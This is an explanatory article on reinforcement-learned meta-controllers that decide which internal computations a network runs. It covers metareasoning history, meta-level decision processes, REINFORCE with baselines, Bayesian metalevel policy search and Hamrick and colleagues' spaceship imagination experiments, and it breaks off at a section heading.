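# Reinforcement-learned controllers that choose which internal computations a network performs

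## What does it mean for a network to choose its own computations?

A neural network is a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Most networks perform the same sequence of operations on every input. An image classifier with fifty layers runs all fifty on every picture, so a photograph of a blank wall takes as much computation as one of a crowded street. Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, point out that this is wasteful, because engineers size a system for its hardest examples and then use the same computation on the easy ones.

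Some networks contain a learned part, the meta-controller, that chooses the next computation while the system is running. It may call for another simulation, pass a question to one model rather than another, or end the process and release an answer. The meta-controller is usually a small network itself. It takes in what the system has computed so far and outputs a probability for each available option. The program then randomly draws one option according to those probabilities and carries it out, which is all that "choose" means here. Different inputs can therefore lead to different sequences of computation, and so can repeated runs on the same input.

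Such a choice is an internal action because its immediate effect is on the system's own computation. An external action is one the system carries out in its environment, such as firing a thruster or making a move in a game. Names vary across papers. Hamrick and colleagues call the meta-controller the "manager" and use "controller" for the part that proposes external actions, as do Pascanu, Li and colleagues (2017) in *Learning model-based planning from scratch*.

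### Four kinds of choice

The choices that researchers have handed to meta-controllers fall roughly into four kinds.

- How long to compute. Hamrick and colleagues trained a system to steer a simulated spaceship past planets with a single thruster burst, and before each firing the meta-controller settles whether to test one more burst in simulation.
- Which component to consult. The same system can test a burst on a crude predictor or on a more accurate one that may cost more to run.
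- Where in a search to look. In Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, a learned rule picks the branch of a search tree that the next simulation follows.
- What to simulate. The planner of Pascanu and colleagues can start its next imagined action from the spaceship's real position or from a position it has already imagined.

These categories are for convenience, and they can overlap. A planner that keeps picking new starting points for its simulations is also growing a search tree, so choosing what to simulate is sometimes the same as choosing where to look.

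All of these choices are discrete, which determines how researchers train networks to make them. Ordinary training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the error, which works only if the error changes smoothly as the weights change. A network either runs a fourth simulation or stops at three, with no option in between, so the error doesn't change smoothly. Hamrick and colleagues ran into this obstacle and recast the problem as one of reinforcement learning, the method researchers use to train game-playing programs and robots.

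### Reinforcement learning, with Sokoban as the example

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. *On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) describes the task as discovering, without a teacher, how to interact with an initially unknown environment to collect as much reward as possible. The puzzle game Sokoban is a good example for explaining reinforcement learning's terms because several experiments on learned search use it.

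Sokoban is set in a warehouse, on a grid of walls and floor squares. The player steps up, down, left or right, and stepping into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, and solves the level when every box is on a marked target. The game is hard because some pushes can't be undone. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, and if that corner isn't a target, the level is lost, though this may not be obvious for another fifty moves. Players who don't look ahead therefore get stuck.

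The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the positions of the walls, targets, boxes and player. An *action* is one of the four steps. A *reward* is a number that arrives after an action; a designer might give 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 0 for everything else. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state, and in modern work it is usually a neural network. The *return* is the total reward from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

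R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later adds 0.729 to the return. Training changes the policy to increase the average return. The average return from a state under a given policy is the state's *value* under that policy.

### World models and planning

A world model lets a program predict what an action will do without trying it, which a policy alone cannot do. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), defines it as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on an agent's actions, written as the probability distribution p(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t). Given the current state s and an action a, the model forecasts the next state, the next observation o and the reward r. State and observation have separate symbols because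 a system may not see everything. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so the two are the same, but a robot with one camera has to estimate the state from all it has seen and done.

For Sokoban, a few lines of code that implement the rules make a perfect world model. In most environments, the model is a network that has learned from experience and makes mistakes. These mistakes compound when the system uses one forecast to produce the next. Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained a second network to interpret the imperfect forecasts, so that the agent doesn't have to treat them as accurate when it makes its final decision.

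Pascanu and colleagues define planning as proposing sequences of actions, evaluating them with a model, and then following a policy that depends on the proposals and their predicted results. An imagination step (Hamrick and colleagues call it a "ponder" step) is a single use of the model to evaluate a proposed action without carrying it out. Pascanu and colleagues also note that a model can be used to evaluate a plan but does not determine how to construct one. A meta-controller can fill this gap. Sokoban, with four possible moves per turn, has more than a trillion sequences of twenty moves. Walls rule out many of them, but too many remain to simulate them all, so something has to select the few worth simulating.

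### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, made famous by the Go program AlphaGo, does the selecting in many games. It builds a tree whose root is the current state and whose branches are actions, each leading to the state that the action would produce. For every action a in every state s it has visited, the search stores a visit count N(s,a) and an average result Q(s,a). It then runs a number of simulations. In the version that Guez and colleagues describe, each simulation goes as follows.

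1. Select a branch. Starting from the root, the search follows one action after another until it reaches a state that it has not visited before, called a leaf. The rule that picks the actions is the simulation policy. A common one, UCT, takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)), where N(s) counts all visits to the state. The first term favours actions that have done well, the second favours actions with few tries, and the constant c sets the balance.
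2. Evaluate the leaf. A network trained for the purpose estimates the leaf's value. Older programs play on at random from the leaf and see how the game ends.
3. Back up the value. The search walks back to the root and corrects each average along the path: Q becomes Q + (R − Q)/(N + 1), where R is the reward collected from that point to the leaf plus the discounted value of the leaf. Then it raises the visit counts by one.

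Suppose the search has visited the root ten times. Pushing left averages 0.6 over eight visits, and pushing up averages 0.5 over two. With c = 1, left scores 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14 and up scores 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the next simulation pushes up despite its lower average. If that simulation collects no reward on the way and ends in a leaf worth 0.8 after discounting, the average for up over three visits becomes 0.5 + 0.3/3 = 0.6. When the simulations run out, the program plays the root action with the most visits.

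Ordinary tree search already varies its computation with the input, but it does so using a fixed formula that a person wrote. Hay, Russell and colleagues argue in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that the formula used in UCT suits a different problem. It comes from the mathematics of slot machines, where every pull wins or loses real money. In tree search, simulating a terrible move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so the formula too rarely tries moves that currently look poor. It also has no rule for when to stop, because the theory assumes that the gambler plays forever. These faults make the formula an obvious candidate for replacement by a learned rule.

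### Where the idea came from

The idea that a program can decide which computations to perform is much older than deep learning. Hay and colleagues trace it to 1968, when Matheson observed that a program could select computations by how much they should improve its final decision, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed guiding chess search this way. Horvitz's 1987 workshop paper, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, approached the problem through medicine, where delay can harm a patient and a complete analysis that arrives late may be worth less than a rough one that arrives now. It divided the value of a computation into the benefit of better information and the disadvantages of obtaining it, with delay as the main example. His 1988 paper, *Reasoning Under Varying and Uncertain Resource Constraints*, applied decision theory to cases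 where the available resources change or are uncertain. Between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald formulated the problem as a sequence of decisions about what to compute next, and used this approach to guide search in the board game Othello, with encouraging results. Their method relied on an explicit model of what each computation was likely to yield, whereas later systems learn which computations to choose from reward.

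In 1990, Schmidhuber described systems of recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, in *An on-line algorithm for dynamic reinforcement learning and planning in reactive environments* and *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*. One network, the model, learned to predict the inputs and rewards that the other, the controller, would receive. The controller could then train on trials simulated by the model instead of in the environment. This work is often described as the start of networks that consult a world model, which is accurate, although the 1990 controllers did not learn when to query the model or what to ask it. Schmidhuber's 2015 report proposed a controller that could learn this through connections into a frozen model. The controller could send the model queries, read the answers, or ignore it. The report left experiments to later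 papers.

By then others had begun to vary the computation inside a single network. Yoshua Bengio in 2013, and Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues in 2015, developed "conditional computation", in which different parts of the network are active for different inputs. Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, from 2016, let a network take a variable number of internal steps before giving an answer.

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, brought these strands together. Hamrick and colleagues trained a meta-controller for problems with one external action. Pascanu and colleagues extended the idea to sequences of actions and let the meta-controller choose which state to imagine from. The agents that Weber and colleagues presented in the same month had fewer choices to make, because they simulated every available first action and continued each simulation with a fixed policy. Guez and colleagues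 then built a version of Monte Carlo tree search from learned components. They argued that the unstructured memory in Pascanu and colleagues' planner made complex branching very unlikely, and noted that nobody had shown the planner to work on problems nearly as hard as Sokoban. Researchers still aim to use computation only where it helps. Zidan and colleagues, for example, describe FutureX, a system that switches on its world model only when a scene is complex enough to call for deliberation.

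### The puzzle

Guez and colleagues trained their network to predict the desired move in labeled Sokoban positions, rather than having it play the game for reward. By that description it is an inference system, which outputs predictions, probabilities or answers and does not act in the world. But its simulation policy makes a long series of discrete choices about where to search, and those choices needed reinforcement learning. The reward was the log-probability that the network gave to the correct label at the end, so training reinforced the search choices more strongly when they led to more confidence in the right answer.

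This matters because some people have hoped that inference systems would be the safe kind of AI. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, quotes Holden Karnofsky's example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to a person. The essay argues that inference improves when a system can select what to look at, how long to keep computing and which outside resources to use. These are "actions internal to a computation", and reinforcement learning can train them. If so, developers who wanted only accuracy would end up applying the training methods of agents to systems that nobody intended to act. Because the argument is about performance, it gives a reason to expect internal actions but doesn't establish whether a system that takes them acquires aims about anything beyond its own answer.

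The simulation policy in the Sokoban network can only pick branches, and its reward measures only the final prediction, so there is a case that it is not an agent in any sense that should concern us. But it was trained by the same procedure that produces game-players and robot controllers, which reinforces whatever choices happened to precede a good score. A system designed only for inference can therefore contain a part that was trained like an agent. Whether that part is an agent in a sense that should concern us is an open question, as is whether its goals, if it is one, extend beyond the computation.

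## How does choosing a computation become a reinforcement-learning problem?

Reinforcement learning needs states, actions and rewards. Sokoban has all three, but a meta-controller's actions are computations, and it isn't obvious how to reward a simulation whose only use is to inform a later choice. Hay and colleagues worked this out for systems that run simulations before picking one of several options. Their meta-level decision process gives a small penalty for each computation, and any positive reward comes only at the end, when the system picks an option.

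### The meta-level decision process

Suppose a system must pick one of k options and doesn't know their payoffs U_1, …, U_k. It can run computations, and each result gives some information about the payoffs. The decision process has the following parts.

- A state is the list of results so far, s = ⟨e_1, …, e_n⟩. The list is empty at the start.
- The actions are the computations still available, plus a stop action, written ⊥.
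- A transition adds one result to the list. If the system runs computation E, the result e appears with probability P(E = e | e_1, …, e_n), which takes the earlier results into account.
- The reward for each computation is −c, where c is the computation cost. The reward for stopping is max_i μ_i(s), where μ_i(s) is the expected payoff of option i given the results in s.

The value of a meta-level policy from a state s is E[max_i μ_i(S_N) − c·N], where N is the number of computations the policy runs and S_N is the state in which it stops. This is the average quality of the final decision minus the average total penalty for computing.

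The formulation applies only if computations affect just the final choice and the total penalty for computing. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, states this condition and notes that it excludes systems whose environment changes while they deliberate. *When to Plan* (2026) addresses that harder case. Its learned policy chooses between a fast reactive controller and a slow planner, and planning uses up time in the task.

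The value of computation is the expected improvement in the final decision from computing further, minus a penalty for computing. The dynamic version assumes that the system will choose all its later computations as well as possible, and the best policy stops exactly when no available computation has a positive dynamic value. The myopic version assumes that the system will stop after the next result. It is much easier to calculate because it requires only an average over the possible results of one computation.

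Tuisov proves that if an inference system outputs a probability distribution, scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, then the myopic value before subtracting any penalty for computation equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about that answer. The Sokoban network of Guez and colleagues had a score of this kind. When the output is a decision, the most informative computation may not be the most valuable. For example, suppose the penalty for a wrong guess is 0.02 for a fair bit and 1 for another bit that is 1 only a tenth of the time. Revealing the fair bit gives more information (1 bit against 0.47), but it reduces the expected penalty by only 0.01, while revealing the other reduces it by 0.1.

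Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. The value of perfect information is how much better the choice would be, on average, if the system knew every payoff. Computation cannot improve the average choice by more than that, so a policy that exceeded the bound would do better by choosing without computing at all.

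The bound applies to the average length of a run, and a single run can be any length. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. After equal numbers of simulated successes and failures of the second option, the two rates are again equally likely. If simulating was worthwhile at the start, it still is, and such ties can recur any number of times.

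Another of their theorems shows that the best policy computes whenever the myopic rule does. The myopic rule computes only when the myopic value exceeds the cost, which means that computing once and then stopping is better than stopping immediately. The best policy could also compute once and then stop, so it won't stop immediately either. It may also compute when the myopic rule would stop, since it may take several results to change a decision.

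### An example with two hidden bits

A small problem shows how the myopic rule fails. A safe option gives a reward of 0.6. A risky option gives a reward of 1 if two hidden bits are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Each bit is 1 with probability one half, and revealing a bit subtracts 0.04 from the reward.

With no information, the risky option is worth 0.25 on average, so the system should take the safe one, which is worth 0.6. Revealing one bit makes the risky option worth 0 if the bit is 0 and 0.5 if it is 1. Both are less than 0.6, so a single bit never changes the choice. Its myopic value is therefore zero, or −0.04 after the penalty for computing, and the myopic rule stops immediately with 0.6.

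Working backwards from the last decision gives the best policy. If the first bit is 1, revealing the second yields a reward of 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, which averages 0.8, or 0.76 after the 0.04 penalty for revealing a bit. Revealing the first bit is therefore worth 0.64, which is the average of 0.76 (if the bit is 1) and 0.6 (if it is 0), minus the same penalty.

| Known so far | Value of stopping | Value of revealing another bit | Best action |
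|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.64 | Reveal |
| First bit is 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 | Reveal |
| First bit is 0 | 0.60 | 0.56 | Stop |

The best policy reveals the first bit and goes on to the second only if the first is 1. It chooses the risky option a quarter of the time, so its average payoff is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70, a gain of 0.10. Because it reveals the second bit only half the time, it performs 1.5 computations on average, which reduces the gain by 0.06 and leaves a net gain of 0.04. Revealing both bits every time would reduce the same 0.10 gain by 0.08, leaving 0.02, so half of the best policy's net gain comes from letting the first result determine whether to continue.

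The bound also holds here. If the system knew both bits without computing them, it would average 0.70 instead of 0.60, so perfect information is worth 0.10. Dividing that by 0.04 gives a bound of 2.5 computations on average, and the best policy uses 1.5.

The myopic rule would have revealed the second bit if it had learned that the first was 1. It fails because the first computation's only value is that it can make the second worthwhile. This happens often in tree search, because a simulation may expose a position worth exploring without changing the preferred move.

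### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Working backwards was easy because the two-bit problem has only nine states of knowledge: each bit is unknown, 0 or 1. With twenty bits there are about 3.5 billion. Some problems stay small, however. Hay and colleagues studied the choice between an option of known value and one with an unknown success rate, where every rate is equally likely beforehand. The best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 when c = 0.01, so a computer can solve the problem exactly.

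Hay and colleagues showed that larger problems can't, in general, be simplified by scoring each computation using only the option it concerns. In their counterexample, one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. If the known value is 0, finding out the first option's payoff improves the choice by 0.25, and finding out the second's doesn't improve it at all. If the known value is 1, the gains are 0.25 and 0.375, so the order reverses. A meta-controller therefore has to consider all the information the system has, including information about options the computation doesn't concern.

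In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm formally analyzed how hard it is to choose computations. In one of their examples, a robot can dig at one of three sites and has time for only some of its tests. Its best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if the result is positive or copper if it is negative. Deciding which test to run first in such problems is NP-hard, even when each option allows at most one test with two possible outcomes. This means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Choosing tests to identify the state of the world is PSPACE-hard in general, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

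Choosing a computation also takes time. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) studied a class of planning problems in which computations can be chosen optimally in polynomial time, and they still called doing so impractical. Time spent choosing reduces the time left for planning, so the system would also have to decide how long to spend choosing, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

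Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose a way to avoid this regress. I. J. Good had defined "type II" rationality as maximising expected utility while accounting for the resources that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian object that finding the ideal deliberation for each decision is often harder than the decision itself. They instead look for the best program that a given machine can run. The designer does this demanding search once, before the machine goes into use, and the program then makes each choice with little computation.

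Training a meta-controller fits this proposal. The system practises on thousands of problems and learns a rule to use in place of the exact calculation. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, describe the usual approach, which is to solve small meta-level processes exactly and use reinforcement learning for the rest.

### REINFORCE

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) gives a method for training any network that makes random choices. The method avoids the obstacle that discrete choices pose for ordinary training, because the probability of each option and the average reward both change smoothly with the weights.

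Let θ be the weights and z one complete run, from the first computation to the stop. P_θ(z) is the probability of that run and R(z) is its total reward. Training should increase the average reward J(θ), which requires the gradient ∇J, the slope of J with respect to each weight.

J(θ) = Σ_z P_θ(z)·R(z)

∇J(θ) = Σ_z ∇P_θ(z)·R(z) = Σ_z P_θ(z)·∇log P_θ(z)·R(z)

The last step uses the fact that ∇log P equals ∇P divided by P. The right-hand side is now an average over runs, so a program can estimate it by running the system and averaging R(z)·∇log P_θ(z). The probability of a run is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probabilities for its choices, and the probabilities of the results that came back. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the results' probabilities drop out because they don't depend on the weights:

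∇log P_θ(z) = Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

The training program therefore needs no model of what each computation will yield. After a run, it makes every choice in that run more probable in proportion to the reward. Williams also showed that the program can use REINFORCE for the network's random choices and standard gradients everywhere else.

These estimates are right on average, but any single one can be far off. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. This leaves the average unchanged as long as b does not depend on the sampled choice z, because the subtracted term averages to b·Σ_z P_θ(z)·∇log P_θ(z) = b·∇Σ_z P_θ(z), which is zero since the probabilities always sum to 1.

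The two-bit problem shows how much a baseline helps. Suppose a single weight controls the probability p of revealing the first bit, currently one half, and the system already handles the second bit correctly. With the standard logistic formula for p, ∇log π is 1 − p after revealing and −p after stopping. The true slope is p(1 − p) times the advantage of revealing, or 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. Without a baseline, a run that stops gives an estimate of −0.30, and a run that reveals gives 0.26, 0.28 or 0.46. These estimates average 0.01 across runs, but their standard deviation is 0.32. Using the average reward of 0.62 as the baseline reduces the standard deviation to 0.06. Reducing the error to half the slope would take about 4,000 runs without the baseline and about 130 with it.

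Even then, the signal is usually misleading, because three quarters of the runs that reveal the first bit end with less than the 0.6 that stopping would have earned. REINFORCE finds the better policy only because the remaining quarter earn 0.92. Williams warned that simple versions of the method can settle permanently on an inferior choice. After a few unlucky runs, a meta-controller may choose to stop so consistently that it rarely gets the experience it needs to correct itself.

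Williams had no theoretical basis for preferring one baseline over another, but experiments clearly favoured one that tracks recent rewards. A newer option is to run the system several times on the same input and compare each run's reward with the average of the others. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) analyses this method for language models. Many training programs instead subtract the average of the whole group, which only multiplies the estimate by (G − 1)/G for G runs, provided that the system being trained also generated the runs.

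Even with a baseline, when the reward arrives at the end of a run, REINFORCE spreads credit or blame evenly over all the earlier choices, so a wasted simulation gains as much as the one that determined the decision. Williams found this version especially slow. A common improvement, explained in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to judge each choice only by the rewards that come after it. This helps less than usual in a meta-level process, because it removes only the penalties for earlier computations, and the main reward still comes after every choice. Guez and colleagues devised their own way of dividing credit for tree search.

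Some designers avoid the problem by learning only a one-step value. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a world model that can refine each prediction up to four times. During training, a small part of the network learns to predict how much each refinement will reduce the error, measured against the actual outcome. Every refinement has its own label, so this part can learn without REINFORCE. In use, the model keeps refining while the predicted improvement exceeds a threshold. Such a rule would stop immediately on the two-bit problem, but it is reasonable when each refinement helps less than the one before.

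### Bayesian metalevel policy search

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, made the learning problem much smaller. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, has only a few weights to learn. It starts from the observation that the benefit of computing further usually lies between two quantities that are easier to estimate: the benefit of one more computation, and the benefit of perfect information. It approximates the value of a computation in a given state as

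w_1·VOI_1 + w_2·VPI + w_3·VPI_sub − w_4·cost

VOI_1 is the myopic value before costs, and VPI is the value of perfect information. VPI_sub is the value of perfect information about only the unknowns that the designer specifies as relevant to the computation. The weights w_1, w_2 and w_3 are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The weight w_4 is between 1 and the maximum number of computations, since one computation may commit the system to the costs of others. The policy runs the computation with the highest estimate and stops when no estimate is positive.

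In the two-bit problem, VOI_1 is 0 at the start, while VPI and VPI_sub are both 0.10. If w_4 is 1, the estimate is positive whenever w_2 and w_3 add up to more than 0.4, so the system reveals the first bit. If that bit is 1, all three benefits are 0.2 and the system continues. If it is 0, all three are 0 and the system stops. A large range of weights therefore produces the best policy.

Callaway and colleagues chose the weights with Bayesian optimisation, a technique for tuning a few numbers when each trial takes a lot of computation. It tries a set of weights on many practice problems, records the average reward, and uses all the scores so far to pick the next set. This is reinforcement learning because reward guides the search, but it needs no gradient. They tested the method on three artificial tasks of increasing difficulty.

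In the simplest task, the system can draw up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting a binary outcome. It earns 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Whatever the penalty per computation, the learned policy was at most 5.19% worse than the best possible policy, and on average it was 20.3% better than the myopic rule. The researchers also used the same estimates to fit the exact value of computation. When the penalty was very small, the best fit relied mainly on the perfect-information estimate. At a penalty of 0.1, it reduced to the myopic value minus the penalty, which makes sense because a system has no reason to plan for a second computation when only one is worth making.

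In the next task, the system chooses among two to five options with unknown success rates. In the hardest task, it plans a path through a branching tree and can reveal the reward at any point in the tree for a penalty. The table gives the average net reward, measured per step of the path for the planning task. Hay and colleagues' "blinkered" rule evaluates any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time. Callaway and colleagues adapted it for trees.

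| Rule for choosing computations | Choosing among options | Planning in trees |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | too slow to compute for large trees |
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | not tested |
| Compute as much as allowed | 0.20 | −1.740 |

On trees small enough to solve exactly, the learned policy reached 98.4% of the best possible score. The deep Q-network, a general-purpose reinforcement learner, had to learn everything from reward alone. It did worse than the myopic rule despite training on more than 200,000 practice problems, over five times as many as the new method used. This suggests that much of the new method's success comes from the estimates its designers built in. But one off-the-shelf learner from 2017 is weak evidence about deep reinforcement learning in general.

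The fourth test included the time spent on choosing. A tornado is approaching, and an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. The penalty is 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a city that is badly hit. Each weather simulation covers one city and takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned policy needed 1 to 3 milliseconds to pick a simulation, and it led to better decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities, at every simulation length. In follow-up tests with unrealistically fast simulations, it often led to better decisions even when it could run only half as many simulations, but it lost this advantage once a simulation took much less time than choosing one. The test shows that choosing simulations can be worth the time it takes, but it doesn't show that this method is the best way to choose, because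 an even division is a weak baseline.

Callaway and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of the method. It needs an exact model of how each computation changes the system's beliefs, and the time to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. In *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), Consul, Heindrich and colleagues reduced the second problem by splitting planning into two stages, first choosing a goal and then working out a path to it. This let them find strategies for much larger problems, and they taught these strategies to people planning up to eight steps ahead.

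In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay used reinforcement learning to control Monte Carlo tree search. His meta-level policy chooses each computation based on the current search tree and can represent UCT, which he used as the starting point for training. He added intermediate rewards because the final reward came after a long delay. In the board game Hex, the trained policies beat UCT when the number of computations was small.

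## How did a network learn how long to imagine, and with which model?

Bayesian metalevel policy search needs an exact model, which nobody has when the computation is a neural network's forecast of where a spaceship will drift. The network that uses the forecast is also still learning. Hamrick and colleagues addressed this case with a system that learned to propose an action, predict its result and decide when to stop predicting, all at the same time.

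### How the system works

The system has four parts. It takes a single external action, such as one thruster burst, and a task loss L_P measures how far the result is from the goal.

- The proposer (Hamrick and colleagues' "controller") is a small network that suggests an action.
- The world models, which they call "experts", predict what a suggested action would do. They can differ in accuracy and in computation cost.
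- The memory is a recurrent network that condenses the earlier suggestions and predictions into a list of 100 numbers.
- The meta-controller outputs one probability for stopping and one for each world model.

A run starts with an empty memory. The proposer suggests a burst, and the program draws one of the meta-controller's options. If it draws a world model, that model predicts where the burst would take the ship. The program then updates the memory with this attempt, and the proposer uses it to suggest a new burst. This repeats until the program draws "stop", and the ship then fires the last burst suggested.

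The proposer revises its suggestion once more after the last test, so no world model has tested the burst that the ship fires. The loop therefore doesn't guarantee that an action isn't disastrous before the agent takes it, although Hamrick and colleagues suggest that consulting the models lets an agent make sure of this.

The total loss adds the computation costs to the task loss:

L_T = L_P + Σ_n τ_{k_n}

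Here k_n is the world model the system uses at imagination step n, and τ_{k_n} is the penalty for using it. If the ship lands with a task loss of 0.12 after four imagination steps, each with a penalty of 0.01, the total is 0.16.

Choosing the steps that minimise this total is a meta-level decision process, with losses in place of rewards. The value of an imagination step depends on how well the proposer uses the result, and the proposer keeps changing during training, a complication the earlier examples lacked.

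### A separate loss for each part

Hamrick and colleagues trained all the parts at once, but not on the same loss.

| Part | What its training minimises | Method |
|---|---|---|
| World models | Error in the predicted outcome | Ordinary supervised learning |
| Proposer and memory | Task loss L_P | Gradients through a world model |
| Meta-controller | Total loss L_T | REINFORCE |

Improving the proposer requires an estimate of how a slightly different burst would have changed the landing. The real environment may not provide this, so training uses a differentiable world model, the critic, instead. Gradients flow back from the critic's estimate of the landing through all of the proposer's earlier suggestions, with the meta-controller's sampled choices treated as fixed.

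Only the meta-controller's training penalises computation. The proposer's training favours good landings, however many imagination steps came before them. The penalty can still affect the proposer indirectly, because a meta-controller that usually stops early gives it practice mostly on short runs. The separation also lets an experimenter override the meta-controller after training and test the proposer with any sequence of steps.

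Because all the parts train together, the proposer starts out untrained and makes poor use of predictions. Imagination then adds to the total loss without improving the landing, so REINFORCE is likely to settle early on a policy of never imagining. To prevent this, Hamrick and colleagues added an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice random. The bonus kept the meta-controller trying different options but caused problems later.

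### The spaceship task

The ship starts at rest and must meet its mothership after exactly 11 steps of simulated motion, with fuel for only one burst at the beginning. A sun and up to five planets stay in place and pull on the ship with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, bending its path in ways that are hard to predict. Hamrick and colleagues generated 100,000 training scenes and 1,000 test scenes for each number of planets.

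They first trained agents that had no meta-controller and took a fixed number of imagination steps, between zero and ten. The table shows the lowest average task loss with each world model on the five-planet scenes.

| World model | What it predicts | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.583 |
| Simple network | The ship's final position | 0.375 |
| Interaction network | The ship's velocity at every step | 0.117 |
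| True simulator | The exact path | 0.0683 |

An interaction network is designed for systems of objects that affect one another. One part computes the effects between bodies, and another uses those effects to predict the motion. Hamrick and colleagues showed the scale of the loss as an archery target whose outer edge is at 0.15 and whose centre is at 0.03 or less. The average loss was almost four times the outer-edge value without imagination, but inside the target with the interaction network.

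Even the simple network's poor forecasts cut the loss by more than a third. Some of that reduction could be an artefact of the extra networks that an agent trains when it imagines. However, the loss also tended to fall as the number of imagined steps rose from one to two and beyond, with networks of the same size. Repeated testing therefore seems to help even when the tests are inaccurate.

### Choosing how long to imagine

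With the two better models, scenes with one or two planets gained little after two or three imagination steps, while scenes with four or five planets needed at least five to eight. No fixed number of steps suits every scene, so Hamrick and colleagues let a meta-controller choose the number, up to ten. They trained a separate version for each of 21 penalties on computation between 0 and 0.4.

Imagination isn't worthwhile when the penalty for each step is high. On five-planet scenes, the interaction network lowered the average loss by at most 0.466, so the total penalty for eight steps outweighs the improvement if each step adds more than about 0.058. The trained meta-controllers took fewer steps on average when the penalty was higher, and their averages were close to the best fixed number of steps for each penalty. Since each penalty had its own trained meta-controller, these results don't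 show that a single one would adjust if the penalty changed after training.

The controllers also varied the number of steps from scene to scene. Hamrick and colleagues measured a scene's difficulty by how badly the agent without imagination did on it, and the controllers took more steps on harder scenes at each step penalty plotted. This is better evidence of adaptation than the averages are, because the penalty stays the same and only the scene differs.

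For each computation penalty, they compared the meta-controller's total loss with that of the best fixed-length agent. The median reduction was 11% with the interaction network and 15% with the true simulator. This comparison is demanding in one respect, because an engineer would have to try every number of steps to find the best fixed-length agent for each penalty. These figures leave out the meta-controller that had the simple network as its only model, because it did badly and its results varied widely.

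Even when imagination carried little or no penalty, the meta-controller reached a lower task loss than any fixed-length agent, so some of its advantage did not come from saving computation. Hamrick and colleagues explain that a fixed-length agent may find a good burst early and then has to remember it through the remaining steps, which is harder to learn. They also found that agents with many fixed steps trained less reliably. A fixed-length agent that fired the best burst it had tested would have avoided the memory problem, and the meta-controller's lead over such an agent might have been smaller.

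### Choosing which model to use

In the next experiment, the meta-controller could pick either the simple network or the interaction network at every step. Hamrick and colleagues trained several dozen versions, each with a different pair of penalties for using the two models. Most versions used the interaction network for the majority of their steps, and the exceptions were those where its penalty was far higher than the simple network's.

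This was sensible, but it rarely helped. Adding a second model made the system more flexible, but only 9% of the versions had a lower total loss than the best fixed-length agent.

Hamrick and colleagues partly blame the entropy bonus. When the penalty for imagining is high, the best policy is to stop immediately every time, but the bonus rewards the meta-controller for sometimes doing something else. For a single choice, the policy that maximises average reward plus λ times entropy gives each option a probability proportional to e^(value/λ). Hamrick and colleagues set λ to 0.2. Suppose that imagination is useless and each step lowers the reward by 0.2. The best policy under the bonus then imagines 27% of the time with one world model available and 42% with two, because the second model adds another option that receives some of the probability.

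The explanation is therefore plausible, and it accounts for why a second model could make matters worse. But Hamrick and colleagues didn't test it by training without the bonus, and they left reducing the bonus to zero during training for later work. The choice of models was also a poor test, because the interaction network was so much more accurate that there was usually little to decide. Choosing between models is useful only if each is sometimes the better option. The researchers planned to try models that complement each other.

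### Choosing where to imagine from

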